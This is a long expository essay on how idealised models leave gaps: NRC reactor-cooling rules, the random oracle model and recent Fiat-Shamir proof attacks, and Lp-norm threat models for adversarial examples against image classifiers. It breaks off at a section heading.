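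Analysts usually add a 95% confidence level to the 95th percentile because they estimate the percentile from a limited number of computer runs. They give each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution, pick a random value for every input, run the simulated accident, and record the highest cladding temperature. They then repeat this with new random values. Each run's temperature has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that 59 runs all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. An analyst can therefore claim, with just over 95% confidence, that the highest of 59 temperatures is at or above the 95th percentile. This use of the highest result follows work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s. Making the same claim for temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together takes 124 runs.

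The confidence figure accounts only for random sampling error. If the program leaves out a physical effect, all 59 runs leave it out. The analyst must also fix the number of runs in advance. A plant is at the edge of acceptability if 5% of possible runs exceed the temperature limit. Such a plant would pass a single set of 59 runs about 5% of the time, but would pass 22% of the time if the analyst could discard failed sets and try up to five. The NRC acknowledged in 1988 that nobody could determine the probability with full mathematical rigour, and asked analysts to state their simplifying assumptions so that it could judge them.

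Of the 21 commenters who addressed whether to phase out Appendix K, then an open question, 17 wanted to let plants use existing models indefinitely, and most of them cited the known margin. Several added that a forced change would be unfair to plants that would gain nothing from a realistic analysis. A plant gains if the calculated cladding temperature limits its power, but one limited by something else, such as its turbine, would pay for a new analysis without any return. The NRC put the value of a 5% power increase at between $18 million and $127 million per plant. General Electric plants could mostly get relief by using a newer model that already complied with Appendix K, while Westinghouse said that the limits restricted most of its plants.

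The NRC agreed to keep the prescribed calculation as an option. It argued that both methods protected the public adequately and that large breaks were so unlikely that the choice between methods hardly affected the risk. The new method was also largely untried. Independent reviewers liked the NRC's procedure for estimating uncertainty, but some doubted that anyone could demonstrate it successfully for the whole accident.

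One commenter objected that the amendment served only to save money and that large margins did no harm. The NRC replied that margins should shrink as uncertainty does, and gave examples of how pessimistic calculations could do harm. Restrictions on the distribution of power in the core made it harder for fuel designers to reduce the neutron bombardment that embrittles the reactor vessel, and inaccurate predictions could lead to worse designs and operating procedures. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the authorities had already asked the industry for more realistic models of small breaks, which are much more likely than large ones. A calculation that is conservative about cladding temperature can therefore make a plant less safe in other respects.

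### The release of radioactive material

The NRC made a similar choice about a second prescribed model, the source term, which specifies how much radioactive material escapes from a damaged core into the containment building and in what form. TID-14844, a 1962 report from the Atomic Energy Commission, assumed that all the noble gases, half the iodine and 1% of the solid fission products escape immediately. NUREG-1465, which the NRC published in 1995, drew on later research into severe accidents. It assumes that the material escapes in stages over hours, with most of the iodine in particles of caesium iodide rather than vapour. In 1999, a new rule, 10 CFR 50.67, allowed existing plants to switch to the new source term or keep the 1962 assumptions.

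The old source term overstates the speed of the release and, to a lesser extent, the iodine, but it understates the caesium. NUREG-1465 assumes that 40% of the iodine and 30% of the caesium escape from the fuel in the first two stages of release in a pressurized-water reactor. TID-14844 counts caesium among the solids, so it assumes a release of only 1%. A designer using the 1962 figures would pay for very fast valves and for filters to catch iodine vapour, but would underestimate the caesium reaching the containment by a factor of 30.

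### Errors under the margin

Appendix K itself contained a non-conservative error. It originally listed a 1963 formula by Dougall and Rohsenow as acceptable for calculating how well a mixture of steam and water cools a rod covered by a film of steam. Later research showed that under some conditions the formula overstates the cooling, so the calculated cladding temperature is too low. According to the Federal Register notice, the NRC removed the formula in 1988 but let plants with already approved models keep using it.

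The NRC argued that these models remained conservative overall, as comparisons with its own best-estimate programs had shown. It also required a plant to stop using the formula wherever it overstates cooling once changes to the model lower the calculated peak temperature by a net 50 °F (28 °C) or more from the 1988 value. This is a better argument than simply calling the models pessimistic, because the NRC had measured the total margin with a successor model and limited how much of it could be lost before permission was withdrawn. But the NRC admitted that the 50 °F figure was a judgement.

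A plant must report to the NRC within 30 days once errors and changes in its model have shifted the calculated temperature by a total of more than 50 °F, counted without regard to sign. If one correction raises the temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the net change is only 10 °F, but the total is 70 °F and the plant must report. Some commenters wanted to report only non-conservative errors, and another wanted opposite errors to cancel. The NRC refused both requests because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. The rule makes plants report some errors even when the final temperature is comfortably within the limit, but it covers only errors that someone has already found.

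Uranium oxide conducts heat less well as it burns, so old fuel runs hotter in the middle and holds more heat when an accident starts. Appendix K requires analysts to account for burn-up, the energy the fuel has produced per tonne, when they calculate conductivity, but some programs that reviewers had accepted did not fully meet this requirement. In 2009 the NRC warned plants that fuel programs approved before 1999 might leave out the decline in conductivity. A second notice in 2011 covered the effect on realistic models, which have less margin to absorb such an error.

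The staff who compared decay heats found that the newer 1994 standard has an error too: it leaves out some heavy elements. Given the same inputs as ORIGEN, it understated the heat by 7.3% at 10,000 seconds. The staff advised against correcting this until the standard's committee had reviewed it, because the pessimistic choices in their proposal more than covered the gap. Their table supports this, since the proposed figure at 10,000 seconds is 18% above ORIGEN's. But an engineer who later replaced those choices with realistic ones would remove the margin that offsets the error.

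Plants have used part of the margin in this calculation to run at higher power. Since a 2000 amendment, NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), they have been able to assume less than 2% of extra power in the analysis, and the current text requires them to show that the smaller allowance covers the error in their instruments. Travers (2000), in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"*, told the commissioners that the purpose was to allow small, cost-beneficial increases in power. A plant that can measure its power to within 0.6% can run at 1.4% higher power and still analyse the accident at the same assumed power as before. The amendment is reasonable if the 2% covered only instrument error, but if it also compensated for some unnoticed problem, the plant has lost that protection.

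Pessimistic inputs also do not directly protect against a mistake in the limit itself. *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (NRC, 2014) proposed new criteria because research had found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle during an accident. McCree (2016) sent the commissioners a draft final rule in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. Ten years later, the eCFR still showed no amendment to 10 CFR 50.46 since 2007. Cladding that stays cooler than calculated will also oxidize less, so the pessimistic inputs may still leave enough margin against brittleness. However, someone has to show this for each type of fuel, because a temperature margin does not guarantee a margin against brittleness.

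In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the NRC rejected other claims of error, denying two petitions from Mark Leyse, who had used data from severe-damage experiments on fuel rod assemblies to challenge the cooling criteria and evaluation models.

### The proposal of July 2026

In May 2025 a presidential order directed the NRC to revise all its regulations. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency's July 2026 response for reactors, would add an optional set of cooling requirements. Under this option, the present design requirements would still apply to pipe breaks up to a "transition break size", while larger breaks, including the severed main pipe, would become accidents beyond the design basis.

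Plants would still have to show they could cope with the larger breaks, but under much easier assumptions. The analyst could use expected operating conditions with no allowance for uncertainty, assume that outside electricity stays available and no other equipment fails, and rely on equipment that does not meet the standard for safety systems. For these breaks, the option would remove both the conservative assumptions of Appendix K and the 95% allowance of the realistic route.

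The case for doing so depends on how rare large breaks are. NRC staff first chose a transition size whose estimated frequency was one break in 100,000 reactor-years, then increased the size to allow for uncertainty and for causes the estimate had left out. The frequencies came from a structured survey of experts, a method used when data and models are insufficient. The staff separately studied earthquakes that cause a pipe to fail by breaking the supports of heavy equipment. They found a frequency of about one in a million years at two plants, but acknowledged that the result varies greatly between plants and that these two may not be the worst cases. If the estimates are right, the old rules require a great deal of effort on an accident that almost never happens, but a plant where the estimates are badly wrong will have little deliberate pessimism in its large-break calculation to compensate.

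Part of the motive for the proposal is a hazard that the old limits do not directly address. The industry wants to burn fuel for longer, but highly burned pellets can crumble and spill through a burst tube. Under the easier assumptions, a plant might be able to calculate that no fuel escapes in a large break. The NRC says plants could rely on this result until better data or analyses allow them to deal with escaped fuel in another way. The proposal would therefore remove pessimism from the calculation of a hazard that researchers do not yet understand well. Its safeguards include limits on how much any resulting change to a plant may add to its overall risk, new criteria for brittle cladding, and a definition of coolability that includes escaped fuel.

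The proposal would also let plants change some calculation methods without asking the NRC first if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying uncertainty. It would raise the limit on the calculated radiation dose to control-room staff after an accident from 5 to 10 rem, and to as much as 25 rem depending on the plant's estimated risk. The NRC says that the assumed accident is a conservative surrogate and that it expects real doses to be significantly lower. The caesium figures are a reason to check that claim separately for each substance and each route by which it could reach the staff.

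The NRC's chairman told reporters in July that he expected the commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. He stressed that the new routes would be optional. A plant could stay under the existing 10 CFR 50.46, which lets it choose between a realistic analysis and Appendix K.

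## The random oracle: an idealised hash function in security proofs

The NRC could measure much of the error in its cooling calculation by comparing it with better programs. Cryptographers have no such comparison for the random oracle, a model of hash functions that they have relied on since 1993 while knowing its main assumption to be false. A hash function is a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, turns a name or a whole film into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the name gives an unrelated output. Anyone can compute the output, but nobody should be able to work back from it to an input or find two inputs with the same output.

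Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, observed that protocol designers expect much more than this from a hash function, for instance that nobody can find an input that hashes to itself. No formal definition covered all these expectations, so Bellare and Rogaway proposed treating the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary box that everyone, including attackers, can query. The box answers each new input with a random output and repeats that output whenever the input is submitted again. The designer proves that a protocol is secure with the box and then replaces the box with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway called this replacement "a heuristic whose success we trust from experience".

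### An attacker who cannot read the code

The random oracle is a threat model because it limits what an attacker may do. The attacker can ask for the hash of any input and use the answers in any way, but can't use the hash function's code, because the oracle has none. A real attacker has the code, which for SHA-256 fits on about a page. A table of a truly random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs would take 2²⁶⁴ bits. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged that a real hash function can't be random because it has a short description.

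This difference can break ordinary protocols. Suppose a bank authenticates payment orders by attaching a tag, the hash of a secret key followed by the order. If the hash function were a random oracle, nobody without the key could produce a valid tag for a new order. But MD5, a common hash function in 1993, processes its input block by block, and anyone who has its output can continue the calculation. An attacker who sees one order and its tag, and knows the length of the key, can append text to the order and compute the correct new tag. Bellare and Rogaway knew of this weakness and advised designers to take precautions such as shortening the output or limiting input length. They expected a suitably modified hash function to work for any protocol not designed specifically to defeat it.

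### Where a proof uses the oracle

Many signature schemes use a function f, such as the RSA function, that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. To sign a message m, the signer computes σ = f⁻¹(H(m)), where H is the hash function, and anyone can check that f(σ) = H(m). Without the hash, a forger could pick any σ and present it as the signature on the message f(σ).

Bellare and Rogaway proved that this scheme is secure in the random oracle model as long as f is hard to reverse. The proof shows how to turn any successful forging program into a method for reversing f. Suppose an analyst has such a program and wants to reverse f at some value y. The analyst runs the program and plays the part of the oracle:

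1. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, the analyst picks a random s and answers f(s). The answer looks random, and the analyst can sign this message on request because its signature is s.
2. For one query, chosen at random, the analyst answers y instead.
3. If the forger produces a signature on that message, the signature is f⁻¹(y).

If the forger asks for a million hashes and succeeds one time in ten, the analyst reverses f about one time in ten million. So if nobody can reverse f that often with the same amount of computing, no such forger exists.

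The first two steps need the random oracle because the analyst has to see every message the forger hashes and choose the answer on the spot. The proof does not cover a forger attacking the real scheme, who runs SHA-256 on a private computer where nobody can replace an answer with y.

### A scheme that fails with every hash function

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. This refuted the belief, held by many cryptographers, that a proof in the model at least ruled out structural flaws, so that an attacker would have to find a weakness in the particular hash function. On that view, designers could respond by replacing the weak function with a better one, as they later did with SHA-1.

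Their signature scheme adds a step to a secure scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a program, with the message's own text as input, and checks whether the output equals the hash of that text. If it does, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise, the signer signs as usual.

With a random oracle that returns 256 bits, any given message has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a match, so the added instruction does no harm. With a real hash function, the attacker asks for a signature on the text of the hash function. The signer runs the hash function on that text and compares the result with the text's hash. These are the same calculation, so they match and the attacker gets the key.

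Canetti and colleagues built the scheme in three stages. The first version checked for only one family of hash functions, so a designer could avoid the attack by choosing another. In the second version, the message can name any program on a numbered list of all efficient ones, so the scheme fails whichever one is used as the hash function. However, no single polynomial time limit is long enough for every program on the list, so the signer would be too slow. In the final version, the attacker attaches a short proof that the program gives the required result, and the signer only has to check the proof.

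No engineer would build a signer that runs messages as programs and sometimes gives away its key. Canetti and colleagues called the schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that any published scheme had such a flaw. Bellare and Rogaway had warned in 1993 that artificial failures were easy to construct, and had required protocols to be "independent" of the hash function. They meant to exclude protocols that depended on one particular function, but they did not formally define "independent", and the 1998 scheme doesn't refer to any particular function. Canetti and colleagues also pointed out that their method could modify practically any cryptographic scheme so that it kept its proof in the model but had no secure implementation.

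### Replacing a verifier with a hash

Later attacks targeted the Fiat-Shamir transformation of 1986, a widely used technique. It starts from an interactive proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering random challenges. For example, the prover may seal data in envelopes, and the verifier then tosses a coin to decide which to open. A prover making a false claim can prepare the envelopes for heads or for tails but not for both, so the verifier catches the lie half the time. A liar has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of getting through 128 rounds.

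In the transformed version, the prover prepares all 128 sets of envelopes at once, hashes them, and uses the 128 bits of the hash as the coin tosses. The result is a single file that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. A liar can now retry in private with new envelopes as often as time allows, but in the random oracle model even 2⁶⁰ attempts succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁸.

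David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that signatures made in this way are secure in the random oracle model. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Goldwasser and Kalai showed that the result does not carry over to real hash functions in general. They found secure three-message identification schemes that the transformation turns into insecure signature schemes, whatever hash function the designer chooses. This brought the problem closer to practice, because the signer no longer needed an instruction to give away the key. But Goldwasser and Kalai had still designed the identification schemes for the purpose.

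### The attack of 2025

In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a proof system that was not deliberately designed to be insecure. The system is based on the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The protocol lets a computer prove that it has carried out a large calculation correctly, so that someone without the resources to repeat the calculation can check the result. Developers had already used systems of this kind to secure blockchains.

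The prover and verifier first agree on a circuit, which is the calculation written out as additions and multiplications. The verifier keeps a short digest of the circuit. The prover then sends a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to a private input w. With Fiat-Shamir, the verifier's first random challenge r is the hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment. Khovratovich and colleagues designed a circuit that does the following:

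1. It treats w as if it were the digest of a circuit.
2. It computes α, the commitment to w.
3. It computes γ = h(w, (0, 0), α), where h is the Fiat-Shamir hash function.
4. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ by one, so they can't both be zero. The attacker nevertheless claims that some w makes the circuit output (0, 0). To check the claim, the protocol treats each output pair as the values of a straight line at X = 0 and X = 1, and compares the lines at the point r. The true output gives the line γ − X and the claimed output gives a line that is zero everywhere, so they meet only at X = γ. If the verifier picked r at random from 2¹²⁸ possible numbers, the false claim would pass with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

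The attacker, however, sets w to the digest of the circuit itself. The circuit then computes the hash that determines the challenge, so γ = r and the two lines agree at the only point the verifier checks. The attacker can then follow the honest procedure for the rest of the proof. Using another hash function would not help, because the attacker could build a new circuit that computes that function.

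In a second attack, Khovratovich and colleagues take any circuit and any false output, and construct a new circuit that matches the original's output on every input, so testing it would reveal nothing wrong. The new circuit ends with a switch, controlled by the pair (γ, γ − 1), that always selects the true output. The cheating prover claims that the pair was (0, 0), which would select the false output, and the check passes for the same reason as before.

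The attack exploits two features of the proof system, which accepts circuits powerful enough to compute the hash function and does not make the prover commit to every intermediate step of the calculation. Traditional Fiat-Shamir signatures lack the first feature because they prove only one fixed kind of statement, such as knowledge of a secret key. Some other general-purpose systems do make the prover commit to every step. Khovratovich and colleagues knew of no attack on protocols without these features, but stressed that such attacks might still exist.

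Experts disagreed about the danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, wrote in September 2025 that he did not expect the result to lead to any practical attack, and called the affected situations "still highly contrived". The cryptographer Eylon Yogev, in a Quanta Magazine passage quoted in Hasnain's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies*, said he believed someone could easily use the attack to steal money. The two may have different users in mind. The basic attack works only if the attacker can choose the circuit, which a service that accepts programs from strangers lets them do.

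### Countermeasures, and new attacks in 2026

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested restricting the circuits so that they cannot compute the hash function, for instance by using a hash function that needs more successive steps than the circuit allows. They left open whether this would be secure. Checking that the circuit contains no copy of the hash function would not be enough, because an attacker can supply the hash function as data to a general-purpose circuit. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, called the restriction highly impractical, since engineers want fast hash functions and proof systems that can handle large calculations.

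They proposed adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes the conversation so far to get a puzzle, solves it, and hashes the conversation together with the solution to get the challenge. If solving the puzzle takes more work than the circuit can do, the circuit can no longer predict its own challenge. The verifier does little extra work because checking a solution is easy.

Arnon and Yogev also located the false assumption more precisely. In the usual proof, the analyst fixes the protocol and the circuit before introducing the oracle, so the circuit can't query it. They changed the model to let the circuit query the oracle. In this model, attacks like the one on GKR work against ordinary Fiat-Shamir, while the version with the puzzle is provably secure. The new model therefore predicts a failure that the old one didn't, which is part of what a successor model should do. But their proof covers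 only three-message protocols, and GKR has many more messages. They also acknowledge that attackers with the code of a real hash function may find methods that their model leaves out.

In August 2026, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to another class of systems, in which software converts a program into a set of equations and the prover shows that the equations have a solution. An attacker who controls the program can prove false statements if the conversion is flexible enough and the first challenge depends on the program instead of the equations. Variants of Spartan and Aurora are vulnerable. Fenzi proposes deriving the first challenge from the equations, and proves that the system is then as sound as the underlying protocol is for equations supplied directly, not generated from a program. This removes the weakness that the conversion introduced, but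 it does not prove that the underlying protocol is secure with a real hash function.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported that six systems for proving that a program ran correctly, including Jolt, Nexus and Expander, did not always hash the claimed inputs and outputs before generating the challenges. An attacker could adjust the claim after seeing the challenge and prove something impossible. A true random oracle would not have prevented this, because the systems would still have left the same data out of its input.

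People still use Fiat-Shamir and the random oracle model despite the attacks. *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to fill a gap in the security proofs for a popular family of proof systems. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, March 2026), a draft for the research group that advises Internet engineers on cryptography, sets out a general procedure for applying the technique.

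### The record and the missing boundary

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what to conclude from their theorem, so each wrote a separate conclusion. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction. One of his reasons was that even if a proof in the model bases a scheme's security on the hardness of a famous problem, an attacker may break every implementation without solving that problem. Goldreich thought the model useful only as a sanity check for rejecting bad designs, and advised against publishing such proofs while readers misunderstood them. Halevi considered it a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards based on schemes with such proofs to those based on schemes without them.

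Halevi also tried to explain why schemes proven secure in the model had resisted attack so well. He dismissed pure luck. The schemes might be insecure but not yet broken, because a proof in the model rules out the easier attacks and the remaining ones take longer to find, but he thought this less likely with every year that passed without an attack. Or the schemes might share some unidentified feature that makes them secure.

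In *The Random Oracle Model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) drew on about two decades of experience with the model and found no evidence that a protocol is weaker in practice because its proof needs a random oracle. They also gave examples of protocols that gained new weaknesses when designers changed them to avoid the assumption.

Avoiding the oracle can also make a scheme less efficient. In 1993, one provably secure way to encrypt without it applied f separately for each bit of the message. With a 2,048-bit f, this turns a 256-bit message into 524,288 bits, while Bellare and Rogaway's basic scheme produces 2,304 bits and applies f once. A more compact alternative existed, but it still needed much more computation than theirs. Researchers have since designed hash functions that make Fiat-Shamir provably secure for particular protocols under standard assumptions, but Arnon and Yogev say these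 functions have limited practical use and are often inefficient.

This record is better evidence than a mere lack of reported attacks, because cryptographers publish their schemes and make careers out of breaking them. But most of it comes from signatures and encryption, where the designer fixes the calculation in advance. Systems that prove arbitrary calculations are newer, and the attacker may be able to write the calculation, so thirty years without a structural break in signatures is little evidence that these systems are secure. Koblitz and Menezes had not found a standard protocol that is secure in the model but insecure with any hash function. The attack on GKR supplied one ten years after they wrote.

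The critics' most serious complaint is that nobody has said where the model can safely be used. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, calls such ideal models "bogus" because they can inspire confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Users could accept a flawed model if they had a list of its safe uses, as engineers accept Newtonian mechanics, but theoretical results make such a list hard to write. Ideally, nobody should be able to find an input to the hash function that has a rare, specified relation to its output. Canetti and colleagues proved that no family of real hash functions can guarantee this for every such relation when inputs may be as long as the function's own description.

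The guarantee is possible for one relation at a time, if inputs are short and a computer can recognise the relation efficiently. Canetti and colleagues describe a construction by Kobbi Nissim in which the hash function contains a long list of random values and returns the first one that does not have the forbidden relation to the input. For 256-bit inputs and outputs, a list of 384 values, or 12 kilobytes, makes the chance of failure negligible. But the designer must specify the forbidden relation in advance. Chen, Lombardi and colleagues note in *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?* that for some protocols, researchers can identify the specific property that the hash function needs.

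For other protocols, the most obvious rule is to use the model only where an attacker cannot make the protocol compute its own hash function. This rule permits ordinary signatures and rules out the GKR attack, but nobody has proved it sufficient. It is also hard to enforce by testing, because the second attack of 2025 works on a circuit that behaves exactly like a harmless one. An auditor would have to examine how the circuit is built, and an attacker can disguise its construction.

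## The attacker who may change each pixel only slightly

A proof in the random oracle model leaves out attackers who use the hash function's code. Researchers who test image classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to name what a picture shows, also rule out actions that real attackers can take. Their attacker may alter every pixel of a picture, but only slightly. In 2013, researchers reported that accurate classifiers could give wrong answers after changes too small for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that the vast majority of work on images has assumed the attacker who makes small changes.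 It calls this a "toy" problem but still defends its use.

### The ball around an image

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of colour images 32 pixels wide and 32 high, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat or a truck. A computer stores each image as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. If δ is the list of changes that an attacker makes, two common measures of its size are

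‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Both belong to a family called Lp norms. The threat model allows every change δ whose norm is at most a budget ε, and researchers call the set of permitted images a ball.

The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Each number can then take up to 17 values, so the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. Neither this ball nor the usual L2 ball, which has a budget of 0.5, contains the other. Changing every number by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget, but that budget allows an attacker to change one number by half the full range.

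A simple case shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and that all the weights have the same size w but different signs. Random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by about √3072 × εw. An attacker who knows the weights can choose every sign so that the changes add up and shift the score by 3072 × εw, about 55 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of the network can still calculate which way to push each number to increase the error. The standard attack pushes every number a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, uses 100 steps of 2/255 by default.

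### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise its average loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), proposed minimising the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum represents the defender. In practice, the developer runs the attack on a batch of images, adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered images, then repeats with the next batch. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the model learns to resist the worst changes that the training attack found, and a better attack may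 find worse ones.

This adversarial training makes models less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design and found the robust models 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. More than half of these comparisons used a similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one, but the 41 exact matches gave a similar gap of 7.92 points.

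Robust models can also perform badly under larger, natural disturbances. On images with severe simulated fog, an ordinary model in the guide by Croce and colleagues got 74.4% right, while three robust models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helped on average across all the corruption types in the same collection, so fog is an unfavourable example. But a developer who trains against the simplified attacker may make the model worse at handling fog, which its users encounter every winter.

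### Where the ball and the eye disagree

If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. A person sees the same picture, but 96 of its 3,072 numbers have changed by the full range. The L-infinity norm of the change is 1, about 32 times the budget, and its L2 norm is √96, or about 9.8, almost 20 times the usual L2 budget. Photographs have softer edges, but a one-pixel shift still exceeds the L-infinity budget if any two horizontally adjacent pixels differ by more than 8 levels in one colour. A classifier can therefore score perfectly against the permitted attacker and still fail on a slightly shifted image.

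The ball can also contain images whose correct label is different. If two images with different correct labels differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel, the image halfway between them lies within 8/255 of both, and a classifier robust around both would have to give that image two labels. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly and keeps labelling the same way under every permitted change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures stability rather than correctness, since a model gets credit for keeping the old label even if the change has made that label wrong.

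Tramèr, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits in 2020. They made changes small enough that some models provably kept their original answer, but people read the altered digits as different numbers, so the models were wrong even though the proofs were valid. They also found that defences against small changes made models worse at detecting when the digit had really changed. The usual limit on pixel changes for digits is about 0.3 of the full range, much larger than for photographs, so this experiment alone does not show that 8/255 is enough to turn a cat into a dog. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by asking a small number of people to label CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their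 original labels.

Muthukumar and colleagues show that no budget can allow every harmless change to an image and exclude every change that alters what it depicts. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L-infinity norm of 240/255. The rose hip was still recognisable after noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turned the picture into something else. Because all four changes have the same norm, any budget allows either all of them or none. They are 30 times the usual budget of 8/255, so the example illustrates a problem with the shape of the L-infinity ball but doesn't show what happens within the usual budget.

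Their alternative, projected displacement, takes account of the direction of a change. For each image, the method selects up to 50 training images from each other class and measures how far a change moves towards each of them. A change that goes halfway to one of these images has a threat of at least 1. Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on 5,000 ImageNet images with 150 corruptions (30 kinds at five strengths). Unlike the L-infinity norm, it allowed a cut-off that admitted most of the corruptions and excluded changes that turned one class into another. In the rose hip example, the label-changing alteration scored 3.16, while the harmless ones scored 0.38, 0.82 and 1.30. The ranking is right, but a cut-off of 1 would wrongly exclude the motion blur, which scored 1.30.

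Projected displacement is a candidate successor to the L-infinity threat model. With a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, the best of six models had 25% robust accuracy under the L-infinity norm and 32% when changes also had to satisfy the new measure. Some increase was expected because the attacker had fewer options. Muthukumar and colleagues ran a standard L-infinity attack and then shrank its changes to fit the new limit, so an attack designed for that limit might lower the scores.

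### Real attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. To get a forbidden picture past a filter, an attacker can crop it, add a border or choose another picture, as long as viewers still get the content. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers who claimed to be improving security to specify what their attacker was trying to achieve and what the attacker could do.

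A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), compared the attackers in research papers with the access that companies allow. Between April and July 2023, the study recruited 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Its 43 questions covered their background, one of their AI projects, and security, including whether outsiders could see the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs, or inspect the model itself.

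Robustness tests normally assume a white-box attacker, who has a full copy of the model. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access that such an attack needs. The share rises to 34.6% for a black-box attack, in which the attacker sends inputs but doesn't need to see inside the model. Black-box attackers usually have to try many slightly different inputs to find one that works, so the researchers compared the query limits that respondents reported with the number of queries that attacks in 11 papers needed.

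| Number of queries | Papers whose attack needs this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | not applicable | 15.6% |
| No answer | not applicable | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a range that is rare in practice. The table overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries.

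The data also differed, with more than half of respondents working with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 numbers, fewer than in one small CIFAR-10 image. Many such inputs are probably not pictures, and it is unclear what an invisible change to a loan application or a sensor log would be. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) report a debate over whether Lp norms have a meaningful interpretation outside images, or even for images.

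Grosse and colleagues found survey respondents through social media, personal contacts and online groups, so their estimated margin of error of about 6%, which assumes a random sample, is too optimistic. Respondents could report only the routes of attack they knew about. The survey also measured access, not the size of the changes attackers make, so it does not directly test the objection of Gilmer and colleagues. Together, the two criticisms suggest that the usual threat model overestimates what attackers know, since few of them have a copy of the model they attack, and underestimates what they can do to an image.

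### Why researchers keep the test

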